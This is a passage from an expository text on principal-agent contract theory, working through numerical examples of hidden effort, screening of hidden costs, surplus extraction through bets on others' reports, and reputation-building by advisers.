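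The state alone is not evidence about effort, but it can be when combined with the outcome. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a natural disaster destroys a crop. The failure is then no evidence of how hard the farm workers worked, and the owner should not penalise them beyond the share of the risk they would carry anyway. In another example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. For any running time, the best contract pays him more if the part that failed was outside his control. Holmstrom concludes that in theory a signal about the agent's action is no different from a signal about the state, because the outcome links the two.

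The result also covers an agent who learns something private before he acts, as in belief reading. An informative signal then has value except in rare cases where its effects exactly cancel out. But the principle shows only that the gain is positive. Holmstrom notes that it cannot exceed the gain from seeing the action itself, which is sometimes negligible.

The original project, in which effort raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, shows how large the gain can be. Suppose these figures are averages over two equally common kinds of job. An easy job succeeds with probability 0.8 whether or not the agent works. A hard job succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and never succeeds if he does not. How much the principal can keep depends on who knows the kind of job and when they learn it.

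| Who knows whether the job is easy | Bonus for success | Principal keeps | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 48 | 16 |
| Both, but only afterwards | 40 if hard, 0 if easy | 64 | 0 |
| The agent, before he acts | 20 | 64 | 8 |
| Both, before he acts | 20 if hard, 0 if easy | 72 | 0 |

When the principal and the agent both learn only afterwards whether a job was easy or hard, the principal stops paying for success on easy jobs, because it is no evidence of effort. The agent receives a bonus of 40 only for success on a hard job, which proves that he worked. He expects to earn this bonus on four jobs in ten, which just compensates him for his effort, so his rent disappears.

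When only the agent knows the state, he exerts effort only on hard jobs. A bonus of 20 is enough to motivate him, because effort on a hard job raises his chance of success by 0.8. But he also collects the bonus when an easy job succeeds, which gives him a rent of 16 on every easy job, or 8 on average across all jobs. A principal who can read his belief can cancel the bonus on easy jobs and reach the first best of 72.

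She could not do as well by offering him a menu of contracts to choose from. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021), in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, prove that a single contract does as well as any menu when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, and the only outcomes are success and failure.

The example favors belief reading because it assumes that a hard job never succeeds without effort. If a hard job succeeded one time in five without effort, the principal would have to raise the bonus on hard jobs to about 26.7, and the agent would keep a rent of 5.3 on each one even though she had read his belief.

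Limited liability also creates exceptions to the informativeness principle. Holmstrom's proof assumes that the principal can adjust the agent's pay a little in either direction, but she cannot cut a payment that is already zero. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that a signal is then valuable only if it is informative about effort at the results for which she pays him. In one of the paper's examples, effort raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 2/3, and a second signal helps show whether a failure was due to laziness. The principal ignores this signal because she pays nothing for failure, whatever the reason.

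By the same logic, if the agent gets nothing for any failure, a principal gains nothing by reading beliefs that only help her distinguish excusable failures from inexcusable ones. In the easy-and-hard example, she gains because knowing the state lets her distinguish successes that took effort from those that did not. Chaigneau and colleagues also consider a principal who cannot pay out more than the project earns. The best contract then gives the agent everything if output passes a threshold and nothing otherwise, and a signal matters only if it is informative about effort at the threshold.

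### Whether she wants an informed agent at all

The table also shows that the principal does better with an agent who knows whether the job is easy, even if she cannot observe his beliefs. She keeps 64, compared with 48 when nobody knows. He avoids wasting effort on easy jobs, and she can halve the bonus.

Sobel (1993), in *Information Control in the Principal-Agent Problem*, finds that when there are two possible outcomes, the principal typically prefers an agent who learns the state before acting to one who learns it afterwards. This holds whether the informed agent learns the state before or after signing the contract. Sobel shows that the result does not hold with more than two outcomes.

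A project that can yield 100, 50 or 0 shows how an informed agent can be worse for the principal. In good conditions, effort yields 100 and idleness 50. In bad conditions, effort yields 50 and idleness 0. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, effort costs the agent 16, and he has no money to lose.

If the agent does not know the conditions, the principal can pay him 32 for a result of 100 and nothing otherwise. If he works, he has an even chance of earning the 32, so his expected pay is 16, which just compensates him for his effort. The principal keeps 75 − 16 = 59 on average.

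If he does know the conditions, this contract fails when they are bad, because he knows he can't reach 100. To get him to work in bad conditions, she has to pay 16 for a result of 50. But he could then collect that 16 in good conditions without working, so she must still pay 32 for a result of 100. On average, she pays him 24 and keeps 51. If she gave up on effort in bad conditions, she would keep only 42.

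Effort is worthwhile in both conditions here, so the agent's knowledge does not improve any decision. He can use it only to judge when he can get away with being idle. If the principal can read his belief about the conditions, she can pay 16 for a result of 100 when they are good and 16 for a result of 50 when they are bad. That restores the 59 she would have kept if he had known nothing.

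## Screening for preferences once the information is known

A principal who knows everything the agent believes can still set the wrong bonus if she doesn't know his effort cost. In the project example, she set the bonus at 40 by dividing the agent's effort cost, 16, by the 0.4 that effort adds to the probability of success. If effort costs him only 10, a bonus of 25 is enough, but she can't tell from his beliefs about the project which cost is his. If she asks, he will say 16 in either case. She can instead screen him by offering several contracts and inferring his cost from the one he chooses. How much she has to pay to do this depends on whether she can observe his effort.

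### The rent from a hidden cost

The easiest case is work the principal can see. Suppose the homeowner and the roofer agree on which parts of her roof are in the worst condition, and she can have any area renewed, starting with the worst parts. Renewing *q* square metres is worth 200*q* − 5*q*² pounds to her, so each extra square metre is worth £10 less than the one before. The roofer's cost per square metre, θ, is equally likely to be anything from £40 to £80, and only he knows it.

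If she knew θ, she would order work until one more square metre was worth exactly what it cost him. She would order 16 square metres from the cheapest roofer, 14 from one whose cost is £60 and 12 from the most expensive, and pay each roofer his cost.

When she does not know θ, a roofer whose cost is £60 can take the offer meant for one whose cost is £61. He does the same work and spends £1 less on each square metre. If that offer is for about 12 square metres, he ends up about £12 better off than the roofer it was meant for. To stop him, she has to let him earn about £12 more than the £61 roofer under his own offer. The £59 roofer must earn more again, and so on down to £40. She can hold only the £80 roofer to zero profit. Adding up these steps gives the information rent:

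*U*(θ) = ∫ *q*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *x* = θ to *x* = 80.

Here *q*(*x*) is the area she orders from a roofer whose cost is *x*. A roofer's rent therefore depends on how much work she orders from roofers whose costs are higher than his. Martimort and colleagues derive this formula for a buyer facing a seller with a hidden unit cost. They also show that the amount ordered must never rise with the cost, or some sellers would lie.

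The formula gives the homeowner a reason to order less from expensive roofers. Let *F*(θ) be the probability that the roofer's cost is below θ, and *f*(θ) the probability density at θ. If she adds a square metre to the offers for a narrow band of costs around θ, she pays about θ for it whenever the roofer falls in that band, which happens in proportion to *f*(θ). She also raises the rent of every cheaper roofer, which she pays in proportion to *F*(θ). For each extra square metre she actually receives, the total is

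θ + *F*(θ)/*f*(θ).

Economists call this the virtual cost. With costs spread evenly between £40 and £80, *F*/*f* is θ − 40. She should therefore treat a cost of £40 as £40, £60 as £80, and £80 as £120. She should order up to the point where the value of the last square metre equals the virtual cost, which gives 16, 12 and 8 square metres from roofers whose costs are £40, £60 and £80.

She can do this with a price list that includes 8 square metres for £640, 12 for £920 and 16 for £1,120. A roofer whose cost is £60 per square metre makes £200 on the middle job and £160 on either of the others, so he picks the middle one. The £40 roofer picks the largest job and makes £480, and the £80 roofer picks the smallest and breaks even.

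If the homeowner ordered the efficient area from every roofer, the work would create an average gain of £987, of which the roofer would get £267 as rent and she would keep £720. Ordering less reduces the total gain by £27 but cuts the rent by £53, so she keeps £747. Learning the roofer's cost would be worth another £240 to her, but learning his beliefs about the roof would be worth nothing because she already shares them.

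### What it is worth to read the cost

In the project example, the agent either works or does not, so the principal cannot ask for slightly less effort when his effort cost is higher. She can only decide whether to pay him enough to work. As before, the project is worth 100 if it succeeds, effort raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, and the agent has no money to lose. His effort cost is now either 10 or 16, with equal probability, and he knows which.

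Suppose the principal can see neither the agent's cost nor his effort. A bonus of 40 makes both types work, and she keeps 0.8 × 60 = 48. A bonus of 25 makes only the low-cost type work, so she keeps 0.8 × 75 = 60 from him and 0.4 × 75 = 30 from the high-cost type, an average of 45. With no bonus she keeps 40, so 48 is the best she can do.

If the principal observes the agent's cost but not his effort, she can pay a bonus of 25 to the low-cost type and 40 to the high-cost type. She keeps 60 from the low-cost type and 48 from the high-cost type, or 54 on average.

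If she sees his effort but not his cost, she can pay for the effort directly. A payment of 16 persuades both types to work and leaves her with 80 − 16 = 64. A payment of 10 would leave her with 70 from the low-cost type, but the high-cost type would not work and would bring in only 40, for an average of 55.

If she can see both, she pays each type exactly his cost and keeps 70 or 64, which averages 67.

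| What the principal reads | What she pays | She keeps | Rent if effort costs 10 | Rent if effort costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Bonus of 40 | 48 | 22 | 16 |
| Cost only | Bonus of 25 or 40 | 54 | 10 | 16 |
| Effort only | 16 for working | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 10 or 16 for working | 67 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the agent's effort cost is therefore worth 6 to the principal when his effort is hidden and 3 when it is visible. With visible effort, she overpays by 6 when she mistakes a cost of 10 for 16, which happens half the time. With hidden effort, the same mistake makes her overpay by 12, because the expected bonus has to be twice the effort cost when an idle agent collects it half as often as one who works.

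The principal gains more from observing the agent's effort than from observing his cost. Observing effort gains her 16 if she does not know his cost and 13 if she does. Both types of agent work in all four cases, so the total gain is always 67, and what is hidden affects only how the principal and agent divide it.

Hidden effort can cause real waste when low-cost agents are more common. Suppose seven agents in ten have a cost of 10. If effort is hidden, a bonus of 25 leaves the principal with 51 on average, against 48 from a bonus of 40, so she chooses the smaller bonus and the high-cost agents stop working. Each of them would have added 40 to the project's expected value at a cost of 16, so the average total gain falls by 7.2. If she could see effort, she would still pay 16 and everyone would work. She stops paying enough for high-cost agents to work once low-cost agents exceed 60 per cent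 of the total if effort is hidden, or 80 per cent if she can see it.

### Why a menu of bonuses does not help

A choice of bonuses doesn't raise the principal's profit here, although the price list raised the homeowner's. Suppose the principal keeps the bonus of 40 and adds a second contract, meant for low-cost agents, with a fixed payment plus a bonus of 25. Low-cost agents make 22 under the bonus of 40, so the fixed payment has to be at least 12 to attract them. With a fixed payment of 12, she pays them 12 + 0.8 × 25 = 32 on average, the same as before. The high-cost agent can also take the new contract, do nothing and expect 12 + 0.4 × 25 = 22, which is more than the 16 he made by working under the bonus of 40.

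*Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, by Gottlieb and Moreira, proves that no menu can beat a single bonus here. If the principal removes every contract from a menu except the one with the largest bonus, every agent still accepts, because he can do nothing and lose nothing. For a given level of effort, each agent had been choosing the contract that paid him most, so removing the others cannot raise his pay. The larger bonus also makes him work at least as hard as before, and the principal gains from any extra effort as long as the bonus is less than the value of success.

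The argument fails if the principal can see effort. In one of the paper's examples, a type A agent who works has a cost of 1 and succeeds with probability ⅔, while a type B agent who works has a cost of ⅔ and succeeds with probability ⅓. The principal offers a choice between a payment of 1½ for success and a flat payment of ⅔, and requires effort under both contracts. Type A's expected pay under the first contract exactly covers his cost, as does type B's pay under the second. Neither gains by switching, so the principal separates the two types without paying any rent.

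She can do this because the two types have different chances of success, and so value the prize for success differently. But in the project example, both types succeed eight times in ten when they work, so any contract that requires effort is worth the same to both before they subtract their costs, and the low-cost agent keeps his 6.

### Lying about the cost and then working differently

Menus can be useful again when effort and results can take more values, or when agents can lose money. They are also harder to design, because an agent can choose a contract meant for another type and then put in a different amount of effort than the principal intended. Economists call this a double deviation.

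Suppose a firm employs sales representatives, and each unit of effort brings in one sale on average. Effort of *a* costs a slow representative *a*²/2 and a quick one *a*²/4. The firm wants effort of 10 from slow representatives and 15 from quick ones.

If the firm can see effort, it pays the slow type 50, which covers his cost. The quick type could claim to be slow and supply the same effort of 10 at a cost of only 25, keeping the other 25. The firm therefore pays him 25 on top of the 56.25 that the job meant for him costs him. The slow type would lose money in that job, so neither type gains by claiming to be the other.

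If the firm cannot see effort, it has to use commission. It pays the slow type 10 per sale, because that is what his tenth unit of effort costs him, and charges him a fixed fee of 50, which takes all his profit. The quick type needs a commission of only 7.5 to supply 15 units of effort. But if he claims to be slow, he earns 10 per sale and chooses effort of 20 instead of 10, for a profit of 200 − 100 − 50 = 50. So the firm can charge him at most 6.25 under his own contract, or he will claim to be slow. At that charge, the slow type would switch to the quick type's contract and make about 21.9 instead of 0.

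No choice of fixed charges solves this problem. The firm has to give the quick type at least as high a commission as the slow one, which means asking him for effort of at least 20. When effort was visible, the firm only had to ask him for at least as much as it asked of the slow type.

Swinkels, Chade and Castro-Pires (2024), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, call their method for such problems decoupling. It has three steps:

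1. Pretend the principal knows the agent's type. For each type, each level of effort and each level of well-being he might end up with, find the cheapest pay scheme that makes him willing to supply that effort.
2. Treat the resulting figures as the cost of effort in an ordinary screening problem, as if effort were visible, and choose the effort and rent for each type.
3. Put the pay schemes from step 1 back in for the chosen efforts and rents.

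The result is only a candidate for the optimum, because the second step ignores double deviations. In a draft with the same title, Chade and Swinkels (2021) show that the candidate is optimal if recommended effort rises fast enough with ability that an abler agent's last unit of effort costs him at least as much as a less able agent's last unit costs him. The sales plan does not meet this condition, because the last unit costs the quick type 7.5 and the slow type 10.

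When decoupling works, the usual conclusions hold even if the agent dislikes risk. All but the least able type earn a rent, and all but the most able supply less effort than is efficient. The pay schemes have the same form as in a problem with hidden effort alone. Chade and Swinkels show that decoupling works if the agent's outside option is good enough.

The condition is exact if effort changes the probabilities of the possible results linearly, which includes any case with only two results. If a candidate fails the condition there, the principal must solve the screening step again with the condition imposed. She then gives a range of types the same marginal incentive, though their pay schemes may still differ. In other cases, a candidate that fails might still be usable. *Online Appendix for “Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection”*, by Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels, describes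 a numerical method with 101 types. The program starts from a trial value for the ablest type's rent, works down to the least able type, and adjusts the trial value until the least able type gets exactly his outside option. It then checks whether the marginal cost of effort rises with ability.

### What an agent does after misreporting

In *Who and How?*, Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025) give a necessary and sufficient condition for a menu to work. Most models specify a contract and an effort for each type. Theirs also specifies what each type would do after choosing any contract meant for another type, such as the effort of 20 that the quick representative supplies under the slow one's contract.

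To make this manageable, they let the agent choose any set of probabilities over results, at a cost that depends on his type. His type and chosen probabilities then determine the pay for each result, up to a fixed sum. An analyst can therefore calculate the rent each type must receive under a given plan, find the pay that supports the plan, and work out what each type would do under every other contract. The last step compares how much an agent's well-being rises with his productivity when he reports truthfully at every level and when he keeps reporting the level where he started. The plan works if truthful reporting always yields at least as large a gain, and if the corresponding condition holds for falls in productivity.

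One of their examples shows how hidden effort can make a screening plan unworkable. The agent chooses his chance of a high result, and more productive types can raise it with less effort. If the principal could control that chance directly, she would ask more productive types for a higher one, and agents would report their types honestly. If she has to use bonuses, her plan may require smaller ones for some of the more productive types. With the example's free constant set to 3, the bonus would start at 67 per cent of the difference in value between the two results, fall to about 62 per cent, and rise again for the most productive types. More productive agents would then take the larger bonuses meant for less productive ones. The best menu therefore gives every type the same contract. Compared with the plan for visible effort, the less productive types work less and the more productive ones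 work more.

Hidden effort can also be irrelevant. In another example, making results less predictable costs the agent extra. The principal sets each type of agent an output target that he can hit with certainty, so a miss proves that the agent disobeyed. Castro-Pires and colleagues find that all the rent then comes from the hidden type, as with the water company whose costs revealed its manager's effort.

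Commission schemes with fixed charges require agents who can pay the charge. When a seller has no money, the buyer can also use his rent to motivate effort, by withholding it if the effort fails. Martimort and colleagues show that this makes the buyer less keen to reduce rents, so she adds less than *F*/*f* to the seller's cost. Without the requirement that output never rise with cost, she would add nothing for the least efficient seller and order the efficient amount from him. Output could then rise with cost near the top of the cost range. When it would, she meets the requirement by ordering the same amount from a group of the least efficient sellers.

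### What changes when she reads the beliefs

How much screening remains once the principal can read the agent's beliefs depends on what each model counts as the agent's type. In Chade and Swinkels's main model, the type is the agent's disutility of effort, which his beliefs about the state do not reveal. A principal who knows the state may be able to judge results better and so pay less for a given effort in the first step of decoupling. She still has to screen agents in the second step, and those with lower disutility still earn rents.

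In an earlier paper by Gottlieb and Moreira (2013), *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, by contrast, everyone has the same effort cost. An agent's type consists of his chance of success if he works and his chance if he does not. The principal cannot tell from results whether an agent succeeds six times in ten without trying or only by working, so she has to pay the idle one a bonus too.

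As a result, the best menu gives a group of agents with poor chances of success a flat payment, and they do not work and earn no rent. If agents are risk-neutral, a neighbouring group all receive the same bonus contract and also do not work, but they earn rents. The principal almost always gets too little effort, even from types near the top of the range, whom standard screening models leave undistorted. She turns some agents away only if she would also do so with full information. In an insurance version, however, where customers differ in how well off they are without cover, she always turns some away.

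All of these results come from the agent's private knowledge of the odds, which a principal who reads beliefs would also have. Gottlieb and Moreira show that a principal who knows the odds can hold every agent to his outside option. She reaches the first best if agents are risk-neutral, but still has to compensate them for risk if they are risk-averse. She also reaches the first best if she sees effort but not the odds, because she can pay for the effort at its known cost. In that position, the project example gave 64 instead of 67 because the cost was hidden.

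In their later paper, the agent's type can include both the odds and his cost of effort, so reading his beliefs reveals only part of it. The earlier example of easy and hard jobs shows how the two interact. The agent knows which kind of job he has, and only hard jobs need his effort. Suppose his effort also costs him either 10 or 16. Effort on a hard job raises the chance of success by 0.8, so he needs a bonus of 12.5 if his cost is 10 and 20 if it is 16.

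| What the principal reads (effort hidden) | Bonus for success | She keeps | Agent's average rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 on every job | 64 | 9.5 |
| Cost only | 12.5 or 20 on every job | 67 | 6.5 |
| Belief only | 20 on hard jobs, 0 on easy jobs | 72 | 1.5 |
| Both | 12.5 or 20 on hard jobs, 0 on easy jobs | 73.5 | 0 |

When the principal can read the agent's belief, the agent's rent falls from 9.5 to 1.5. All of the remaining rent goes to the low-cost type, who receives an expected 16 on each hard job for effort that costs him 10. The principal still offers a single bonus for hard jobs, because sorting agents by their cost remains unprofitable.

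Reading the agent's beliefs also halves what the principal would gain by learning his cost, from 3 to 1.5, because she then overpays the low-cost type only on hard jobs instead of on every job. If hard jobs succeeded one time in five without effort, learning his cost would be worth 4 to her if she couldn't read his beliefs and 2 if she could. In the original project, the agent has no private information about the odds, so she learns nothing new from reading his beliefs, and learning his cost is still worth 6.

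## Testing whether beliefs give preferences away

In the examples so far, the principal could learn nothing about the agent's preferences from his beliefs. In practice, beliefs and preferences are often correlated. Suppose two roofers work in the same town, and each will replace the homeowner's rotten roof for £6,000 if he is short of work or £8,000 if he is busy. Usually both are short of work or both are busy. A roofer who is short of work therefore thinks there is a two-in-three chance that his rival is too, while a busy one puts that chance at one in three. A homeowner who knows a roofer's belief can work out his price. She can then pay each roofer the least he will accept and gain £5,000 on average, instead of the £4,000 she would gain by offering everyone £8,000.

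### Betting on other people's reports

Economists found a way to infer preferences from beliefs without observing either directly. In *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985), Crémer and McLean gave conditions under which a seller can take the buyers' entire surplus. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), they identified all the auctions in which a seller can earn as much as if he knew what each bidder is willing to pay. The seller offers bidders bets on each other's reports, which exploit what the bidders know about each other and he does not.

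Neeman explains the method with two people who must decide whether to provide a shared good. Suppose the good is a street lamp that costs £540. Each person is equally likely to value it at £600 (type H) or at nothing (type L), so it is worth putting up if at least one of them is type H. Either can refuse to pay.

Suppose first that the two neighbours' types are independent. An H who claims to be an L still gets the lamp whenever the other neighbour is an H, which is half the time, and this is worth £300 to him. The planner therefore cannot charge an H more than £300 on average, and she cannot charge an L anything. Since each neighbour is an H half the time, the two together pay at most £300 on average, but putting up the lamp whenever it is worth having would cost £405 on average. When exactly one neighbour wants the lamp, the planner puts it up only 61 per cent of the time under the best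 rule that covers the lamp's cost.

Now suppose each neighbour thinks the other has a two-in-three chance of sharing his type. The planner can attach a bet to each report.

| Neighbour's own report | If the other reports L | If the other reports H | Average value to an L | Average value to an H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Wins £600 | Loses £1,200 | £0 | −£600 |
| H | Loses £1,200 | Wins £600 | −£600 | £0 |

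An H who claims to be an L now gets a free lamp two times in three, which is worth £400 to him, but he loses £600 on the bet. So he does better telling the truth, even if the planner charges him the full £600 for the lamp. On average, the two neighbours then pay £600 between them and the lamp costs £360. The bets cost honest neighbours nothing on average, and no one keeps any rent.

### Two types who share a belief

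Neeman objects that this works only if no two types have the same belief but different preferences. He adds a third type, LH, who believes the same thing about his neighbour as an H does but, like an L, does not value the lamp. An LH might live among people who walk home after dark but drive everywhere himself.

Suppose LH is as common as H. In Neeman's model, an L then thinks his neighbour is an L with probability 1/2, and an LH or an H with probability 1/4 each. Both an H and an LH put these probabilities at 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. The planner can still use bets to separate the L from the other two, but not the H from the LH, because any bet on the neighbour's report has the same average value for both.

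If both neighbours reveal an L's belief, neither wants the lamp. If only one does, the planner can ask the other to pay for the lamp himself. He will agree if he is an H and refuse if he is an LH, which is the right decision in each case. The method fails when both reveal the belief that H and LH share. Each is then equally likely to want the lamp or not, whatever the other wants, so the planner faces the same problem as when the types were unrelated. The two would pay at most £300 on average towards an expected cost of £405.

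Moving money between these cases does not help. An H who claims to be an LH gets a free lamp whenever his neighbour is an H. This happens two times in five, so the false claim is worth £240 to him, and he will therefore pay at most £360. Over all pairs of neighbours, that brings in an average of £257, while the lamp costs an average of £309.

The planner could stop the free ride by refusing to put up the lamp when both neighbours have an H's belief and one says he does not want it. She could then charge every H the full £600, but 29 per cent of pairs would go without a lamp they should have. If LH were a fiftieth as common as H, this would affect about 1 per cent of pairs. Neeman shows that the waste disappears as LH becomes rare, and that when beliefs do not determine preferences, the probability of providing the good falls towards zero as the group grows.

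In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) give a general definition in which beliefs determine preferences if, with probability one, no two types of the same player have the same belief. They prove that a seller cannot take the whole surplus unless this condition holds. Suppose two types of bidder have the same belief but value a painting at £100 and £80. If the seller takes all £80 from the second type, the first type can make the same report, expect to pay the same amount, and keep £20.

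A looser link between belief and preference can still help the homeowner. Suppose that 80 per cent of the roofers who think their rival is short of work would accept £6,000, and 80 per cent of the others want £8,000. The homeowner should offer £6,000 to the first group and £8,000 to the second. She gains an average of £4,800 from the first group and £4,000 from the second, so her overall average rises from £4,000 to £4,400. However, one roofer in ten now turns down a job worth doing, so the average combined gain falls from £5,000 to £4,600. If both figures were only 60 per cent, offering the first group £6,000 would gain her just £3,600 on average, so she would do better to ignore beliefs and offer everyone £8,000.

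### What the bets require

Bets can fail even when every type has a different belief. Crémer and McLean's exact condition for a finite number of types is that no type's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of the agent's other types (Gizatulina and Hellwig, 2017, *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*). For example, suppose a careful inspection leaves a roofer either 90 or 10 per cent sure that the rafters have rotted, while a quick look leaves him 50 per cent sure. To the 50 per cent roofer, a bet on what the builders eventually find is worth the average of what it is worth to the other two. A bet that costs each of them £1,000 on average therefore costs him £1,000 on average too. If his rent is smaller than theirs, any bet that keeps them away from his contract also overcharges him. *Elicitability* (2025) cites a similar result by Strulovici for auctions in which some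 bidders are better informed than others.

With infinitely many types, a seller may have to leave the agents a little surplus. McAfee and Reny showed that, under a similar condition, a finite menu of contracts can reduce every agent's surplus below any positive amount the seller chooses. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) gives a counterexample in which even an infinite menu cannot extract all the surplus.

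*Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) quotes McAfee and Reny's further conclusion that the slightest correlation is "enough to render private information valueless". But the bets grow as the correlation weakens. If each neighbour thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that the other is the same type, the free ride is worth £306 to an H. To deter him, the planner has to offer a bet in which an L wins about £7,500 or loses about £7,800, to pay for a £540 lamp. An L who dislikes risk will want compensation for taking that bet, and one with little money cannot take it. Neeman reports a proof by Robert that agents who are risk-averse or have limited liability therefore keep some rent when their types are nearly independent.

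The neighbours can also defeat the bets by colluding. When one is an L and the other an H, each loses £1,200 if both report honestly, but each wins £600 if they agree to report L. Colluding leaves them £3,600 better off in total, and the planner pays out £1,200 without putting up a lamp. Laffont and Martimort showed that collusion, too, lets agents keep rents when their types are nearly independent.

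Most familiar auctions do not include such bets. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) shows that a seller cannot take all the rent if bidders' payments depend only on their bids. But Liu and colleagues prove that a seller who controls what the bidders learn can take the whole surplus in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, even if the bidders' signals are independent. He designs the signals so that the winner's estimate of the item's value equals the price.

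These limits on bets do not apply to a principal who reads beliefs directly. She can see that a roofer is 50 per cent sure without asking him to stake anything, and neighbours cannot mislead her by coordinating their reports. But she can still infer preferences only if beliefs determine them and she knows which preference goes with which belief.

### How often beliefs determine preferences

In models with a fixed, finite number of types, Crémer and McLean's condition almost always holds if the bets can depend on at least as many outcomes as there are types. Heifetz and Neeman object that an analyst has no reason to fix the number of types in advance. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure of a model in which beliefs determine preferences, but allows a 1 per cent chance that the right model is one in which they do not. Her combined model includes the types from both, so some of its types share a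 belief but differ in preference. Heifetz and Neeman prove that if a family of models includes all such mixtures and at least one model in which beliefs do not determine preferences, the models in which they do make up a negligible part of the family.

Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reach the opposite conclusion using a topological definition of what is typical. The two results can both be true, because a set can be large in the topological sense but small in length. For example, one can surround every fraction between 0 and 1 with an interval so small that the total length of the intervals is less than 0.01. Every number between 0 and 1 has points from these intervals arbitrarily close to it, which makes their union topologically large, but the union covers less than 1 per cent of the line from 0 to 1.

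Gizatulina and Hellwig also find that full extraction, or something arbitrarily close to it, is typical in the topological sense. They argue that the families of models Heifetz and Neeman study are unusual. They also point out that Chen and Xiong's proof relies on the ability to exclude individuals, so it does not cover goods such as a street lamp, which shines on everyone. But they agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in practice, because a designer rarely knows precisely what each type believes.

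This dispute is about the set of all possible models, so it is little help to a principal dealing with a particular group of agents. She would learn more by finding agents with the same belief and measuring how much their lowest acceptable prices differ.

### Knowing beliefs only roughly

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) studies a designer who knows only a range of beliefs each type might have. Suppose the planner knows that an L puts the chance of his neighbour being an L within five percentage points of two-thirds. The bet in the table could then be worth anything from −£90 to £90 to him. She has to add £90 to be sure he takes part, which could make the bet worth as much as £180 to him. If she knew his belief to within one point, she would have to add only £18.

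Lopomo and colleagues define full extraction as leaving the agent with no surplus under at least one belief in the agent's range. By this definition, full extraction remains possible when there is a little uncertainty about beliefs, but not when there is too much. When the ranges for different types overlap enough, the designer can only offer everyone the same contract.

Ollár and Penta (2025), in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, separate using agents' beliefs to get honest reports from using them to capture the agents' rents. They divide each payment into a standard part, which depends on preferences and the decision rule, and an extra part based on beliefs. Suppose the designer knows how an agent's expectation of some feature of the others' types, such as their average, changes with his own type. If that expectation never stays flat as his type changes, she can design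 the extra part so that he reports honestly under any decision rule. She usually still has to leave him a rent, which shrinks as she learns more about his beliefs and can disappear if she knows them exactly. They also quote Crémer and McLean, who wrote that intuition and informal evidence suggest their own result is "counterfactual".

A designer who knows nothing about agents' beliefs may do best with a rule that ignores those beliefs. Zhang and Zhou give conditions under which such a rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. For votes between two options, the rule is a generalised form of majority voting.

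### Inferring preferences from choices

A principal can also learn about an agent's preferences from his choices, and she learns more if she knows his beliefs. In the earlier example with two projects, the agent enjoys working on project A even when it is bound to fail. Suppose the principal reads that he thinks B is the suitable project, and offers a bonus of 40 for success on either. B is then worth 16 to him after the cost of his effort. If he recommends A, he must value his enjoyment of it at 16 or more, and if he recommends B, at 16 or less. Without knowing his belief, she could not draw the first conclusion, because he might have recommended A believing it was the suitable project.

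She can narrow the range by changing the bonus. With a bonus of 20, he would make no effort on B but could still expect to earn 8 from it, so his choice shows whether his enjoyment of A is worth more or less than 8. If she knows only at first that this enjoyment is worth between 0 and 32, she can reduce the range to a width of 2 with four well-chosen bonuses.

This assumes that the agent chooses as if no one will use his choice later. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second person can become credible by reliably providing accurate information or useful services, and may eventually benefit from exploiting this reputation.

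Suppose a client has a small job for an adviser, followed by a large one. On the small job, she gains 10 from good service and loses 20 from a betrayal, while a disloyal adviser gains 15 by betraying her. All three figures triple on the large job. A loyal adviser always serves her well. Because she reads his beliefs, she can tell a betrayal from an honest mistake, and she dismisses anyone who betrays her.

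If she is initially 70 per cent sure that the adviser is loyal, she learns nothing from the small job, because a disloyal adviser behaves exactly as a loyal one would. He could take 15 now, but he will get 45 if he waits. She is still 70 per cent sure when she gives him the large job. Her average gain is 3 from that job and 13 over both. If she gave him the large job first, a disloyal adviser would betray her and reveal himself, but her average gain over both jobs would be only 10, because he would never do any useful work for her.

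If she is only 50 per cent sure that an adviser is loyal, she will not offer the large job unless the small one gives her some evidence of loyalty. If every disloyal adviser behaved well on the small job, good conduct would be no evidence, she would not offer the large job, and they would gain nothing by waiting. In equilibrium, half of the disloyal advisers betray her on the small job and the other half imitate a loyal adviser. Good conduct then raises her confidence from 50 to 67 per cent, just enough for her to break even on the large job. She offers it to one in three of those who behaved well, so a disloyal adviser expects 15 whether he betrays her on the small job or waits for the large one. Her average gain over both jobs is 2.5.

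A disloyal adviser imitates a loyal one only if he expects a larger opportunity later, and the client can read this expectation because it is a belief. If she sees that he thinks the small job is his last, she knows that he would betray her on it if he were disloyal. She then loses 5 on average on the small job, but can safely give the large one to anyone who behaved well, for an average gain of 10 over both jobs. This works only while advisers wrongly think the small job is their last. Once they expect a second job, she has to find tests in which a disloyal adviser would lose a lot by imitating a loyal one.

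## Deciding when to read and what to promise first

In the screening examples, the agent knew his cost of effort before he signed the contract. Suppose instead that he signs first and then finds out whether the work will cost him 10 or 16, with equal chances. The project is the same as before, and the principal can see whether he works. If she pays him 16 for working, she keeps 64, while he makes 6 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 3, so he is willing to pay a fee of 3 for the contract. With the fee, the principal keeps 64 + 3 = 67. She would keep the same amount on average if she could read his cost and pay him exactly that, so she gains nothing from being able to read it.

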